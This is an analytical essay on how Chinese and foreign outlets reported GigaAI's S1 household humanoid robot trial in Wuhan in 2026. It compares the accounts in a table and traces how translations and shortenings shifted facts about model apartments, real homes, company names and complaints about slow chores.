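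The websites of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, carried three different accounts within three days. The English site reprinted a China Daily report that a free trial would start in the third quarter. On the Spanish site, Diario del Pueblo's *El primer robot humanoide de uso general de China* (2026) was a translation of the Global Times article, published under the site's own byline without naming the Global Times. The Japanese site followed 武 and reported that 100 robots were already in a community. It kept Shang's remark about cost but left out the family trial and the residents' doubts.

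### How three facts changed

The table compares seven June reports about the S1 on three points.

| Report | Where the S1 worked | Whether 100 were with families | Whose housework was slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 武 | An apartment in Optics Valley | In a "community"; families could apply later | No complaint |
| Shen and Du | "a model apartment", but also "real household scenarios" | "have entered household testing" | Unnamed robots' |
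| China Daily | In a promotional video | No, the trial was still to come | No complaint |
| eWeek, 7 June | "model homes" | "into household environments" | Apparently the S1's |
| Diario del Pueblo | A model apartment, but also real homes | Testing "en hogares" (in homes) | "estos robots" (these robots') |
| Japanese edition | An apartment | In a local community | No complaint |
| Stuff | Not stated | No, they "will enter service in homes" | No complaint |

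The Global Times made clear that the flat was a model apartment. 武 had called it only a *gongyu*, an apartment, and the Japanese edition used an equally neutral word, so readers of either could have thought it was somebody's home. But the Global Times article also referred to "real household scenarios", and its headline to "real-home trials". Near the end, Zhu says that trials "will be opened to real households in the third quarter".

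Much of the confusion probably started with the word "scenario". Chinese technology writing uses *changjing* (场景) for any setting in which a product is meant to work, so a mock kitchen can be a household *changjing*. Wu used the term to describe a robot designed for the home. In English, "real household scenarios" sounds like real households, and eWeek called the trial "real-home" while describing model homes in the text.

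geekspin's *China is sending free robot housekeepers into homes* dropped the qualification altogether. It described the S1 performing its morning routine "in a real apartment", though the routine comes from the promotional video that China Daily had summarised. The subheading has the company already "placing humanoid robots inside real homes for free". Further down, the article describes the first placements as imminent and the public trial as planned for the first half of 2027. That was the date from May, although China Daily, one of geekspin's listed sources, had since reported a start in the third quarter of 2026. Someone who read only the top would have thought that families already had the robots.

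The reported location of the 100 robots changed in a similar way. 武 placed them in a *shequ* (社区), a residential community. Shen and Du then described "household testing", and eWeek wrote in its headline that GigaAI was sending them "Into Homes". Each change was small, but together they put the robots in occupied homes, which 武's report had not established.

The complaints about slow housework shifted more clearly to the S1. Shen and Du attributed them to users of "robots' housekeeping services", without "the" or a company name. Their next paragraph began with GigaAI's plans for an upgraded S2, so the upgrade seemed intended to fix the faults just listed. The Spanish translator wrote "estos robots" ("these robots"), which in an article about the S1 can only mean the S1. eWeek introduced the same complaints by saying that "the robots are still far from" being capable assistants and reported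 that "the robot can spill water".

eWeek also changed "four books" to "a few books". The number was the best clue that the complaint concerned X Square's robot, and a reader of eWeek no longer had it to search for.

eWeek also presented Li's remarks as more direct than the Global Times had. In the Global Times, Shen and Du paraphrased what Li had told the magazine Vista. eWeek wrote that Li "told Global Times" about robots' trouble with grasping and folding, and put quotation marks around the newspaper's paraphrase about the value of domestic labour. Li had presumably spoken to Vista in Chinese, so the quoted English words are Shen and Du's. eWeek also credited unnamed experts with the view that the complaints show a gap between demonstrations and practical use. The view is reasonable, but neither the Global Times nor China Daily had quoted anyone expressing it.

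### Wrong names and Stuff's check

The most obvious error appeared in Poland on 9 June. In *Chińczycy wiedzą, czego oczekujemy od robotów*, an article for the technology site CHIP, Kowal (2026) named the S1's maker as AgiBot, a different Chinese robot company. The article cites the Global Times, which had correctly named GigaAI. Perhaps Kowal thought of the better-known company first, since the article also lists AgiBot among China's leading makers.

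English-language articles called the robot's maker GigaAI, Hubei Giga World, Hubei Jijia Shijie or, mistakenly, GigaBrain. They called the robot the SeeLight S1, the Shiguang S1 or Xiaoguang. A search for one set of names can easily miss articles that use another.

Some errors came from shortening. After introducing the developer as Hubei Giga World Robot Co, geekspin wrote that "Hubei would gather the information" the robot generates at work. Because Hubei is a province, readers could think its government would collect recordings from family homes. geekspin also credited GigaAI with Huang Quanzhou's forecast that humanoids would appear first in expensive housing and care homes, although Huang works for the Innovation Center.

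Humanoid.guide, citing Fast Company, reported that GigaAI was founded in 2025, and geekspin repeated the date. The company was founded in 2023. The later year may be when it set up its Wuhan business, but that is a guess. Both sites correctly reported that Huawei's investment arm had invested in the company.

Stuff, a South African technology site, was the only outlet that reported trying to verify the story. In mid-June it looked for the S1 on the Beijing company's website and found only the "extremely similar-looking" Maker H01, a GigaAI robot for which the company has published test results. Its article therefore repeatedly uses "reportedly" and "supposedly", and it said the work in homes would start later in the year.

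The missing listing was weak evidence against the S1, which GigaAI had already shown live. A small company's English website may lag behind its products, and the S1 has its own brand. A search for the Chinese names would have found much more. The check was still useful because it showed foreign readers that the manufacturer offered them no specifications to compare with the news reports.

Stuff's report also contains slips. It credited the story to the South China Morning Post, but the long quotation from Zhu comes from the Global Times interview of 7 June, more than two weeks after Changjiang Daily's. Either the Post ran a second article or Stuff mixed two sources. Stuff also listed "cleaning tablets" among the S1's chores, almost certainly a garbled version of clearing tables.

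AFP mentioned GigaAI in one sentence on 11 June, correctly describing the deployment as still to come by saying that the company "plans to deploy" 100 robots. It placed them in "central Wuhan", but the offer was to families across the city. AFP probably meant Wuhan, in central China.

### What the coverage emphasised

武's report focused mostly on local industry, closing with Hubei's investment fund, its target for local components and the growing number of "Wuhan-made" robots. China Daily gave more space to families, with messages from the exhausted mother and the couple aged 75, followed by Huang's comments on ageing and two-income households. The Global Times focused more on why housework is hard for a machine.

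These outlets were all state-run, but their coverage differed. Within a month, another state-run outlet, Science and Technology Daily, ran a headline asking why humanoids that kept making news had such trouble getting into homes. The article, by 房 and colleagues, listed the S1 among the promising projects but gave much more attention to unsolved problems. The newspaper's website had reprinted 武's cheerful report in June.

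Foreign coverage varied as much. Kowal was more enthusiastic than the Global Times. Kowal's article cites an Associated Press figure that China made about 85 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, and a subheading says that China wants to lead the field and seems to be doing so already. Kowal was most hopeful about the robots' use in caring for old people, in Europe as well as China. The article also embeds a 22 May post by Shenzhen Channel, a Chinese media account on X, that calls the S1 "capable of cooking"; during the June visit, the robot was shown using a microwave.

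eWeek presented the subject as a contest between two national approaches. Its May article contrasted the San Francisco start-up Gatsby, whose remote workers take over difficult tasks, with a Chinese industry building machines that "think and act entirely on their own". The contrast does not hold, because X Square in Shenzhen also has remote workers who take over when its robot gets stuck.

English-language outlets also described the S1 as a servant. Fast Company called it a butler, Oneindia a maid and China Daily a housekeeper, while GigaAI prefers "family partner". The company's term plays down the chores, which suits GigaAI because the robot was still slow at them. "Butler" overstates the robot's abilities, since it suggests a skilled worker who needs no supervision.

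AFP had the best outside commentary. Valeria Alessandra Macalupu Chira of Queensland University of Technology asked where the data from home robots goes and who looks at it. Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore said that the field was at "a very elementary stage", that people still had to supervise the robots and press the emergency stop, and that the industry had no recognised safety standards. China Daily printed Ye Yun's assurance about data without an independent comment, although the trial was in homes with children.

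AFP's experts and Rolston were discussing home robots in general. Wang and Guo run companies that compete with GigaAI for the same investors. Investors had put more than 57.7 billion yuan (8.5 billion dollars) into Chinese embodied AI by early June, well above the total for 2025, according to figures AFP cited. None of the sceptics seems to have seen an S1 at work. Foreign coverage was therefore often more doubtful than Chinese coverage without being better informed about the robot.

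### Visits to homes

No outlet, Chinese or foreign, seems to have visited a family living with an S1. 武 came closest, reporting from the apartment where GigaAI had trained the robots. 房 and colleagues wrote about the community test in July, using photographs from the company. In August, 今日热点网 carried a promotional text claiming that SeeLight was the first consumer robot brand to operate at scale in homes. Its headline is labelled "Media focus", but the text is written in the first person plural, like an advertisement, and doesn't name any tenants or describe their flats.

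Journalists did see X Square's robot in homes. AFP watched it in a customer's flat in Beijing, and a Straits Times correspondent booked it for her own home in Shenzhen. Lim (2026), in *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*, describes a boxy white robot that arrived with a housekeeper and a young engineer. It did only simple tasks and stayed in the living area, and the rest of the headline reads "An auntie did most of the chores".

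Asia News Network carried Lim's article one day before it carried China Daily's on the S1. Lim's article described how another company's robot coped with a stranger's living room, while China Daily's described what the S1's maker hoped its robot would do. No tenant's account of the S1 seems to have been published. To write an article like Lim's about the S1, a reporter would need to spend an afternoon in an occupied flat in 光谷之寓 with a tenant willing to talk.
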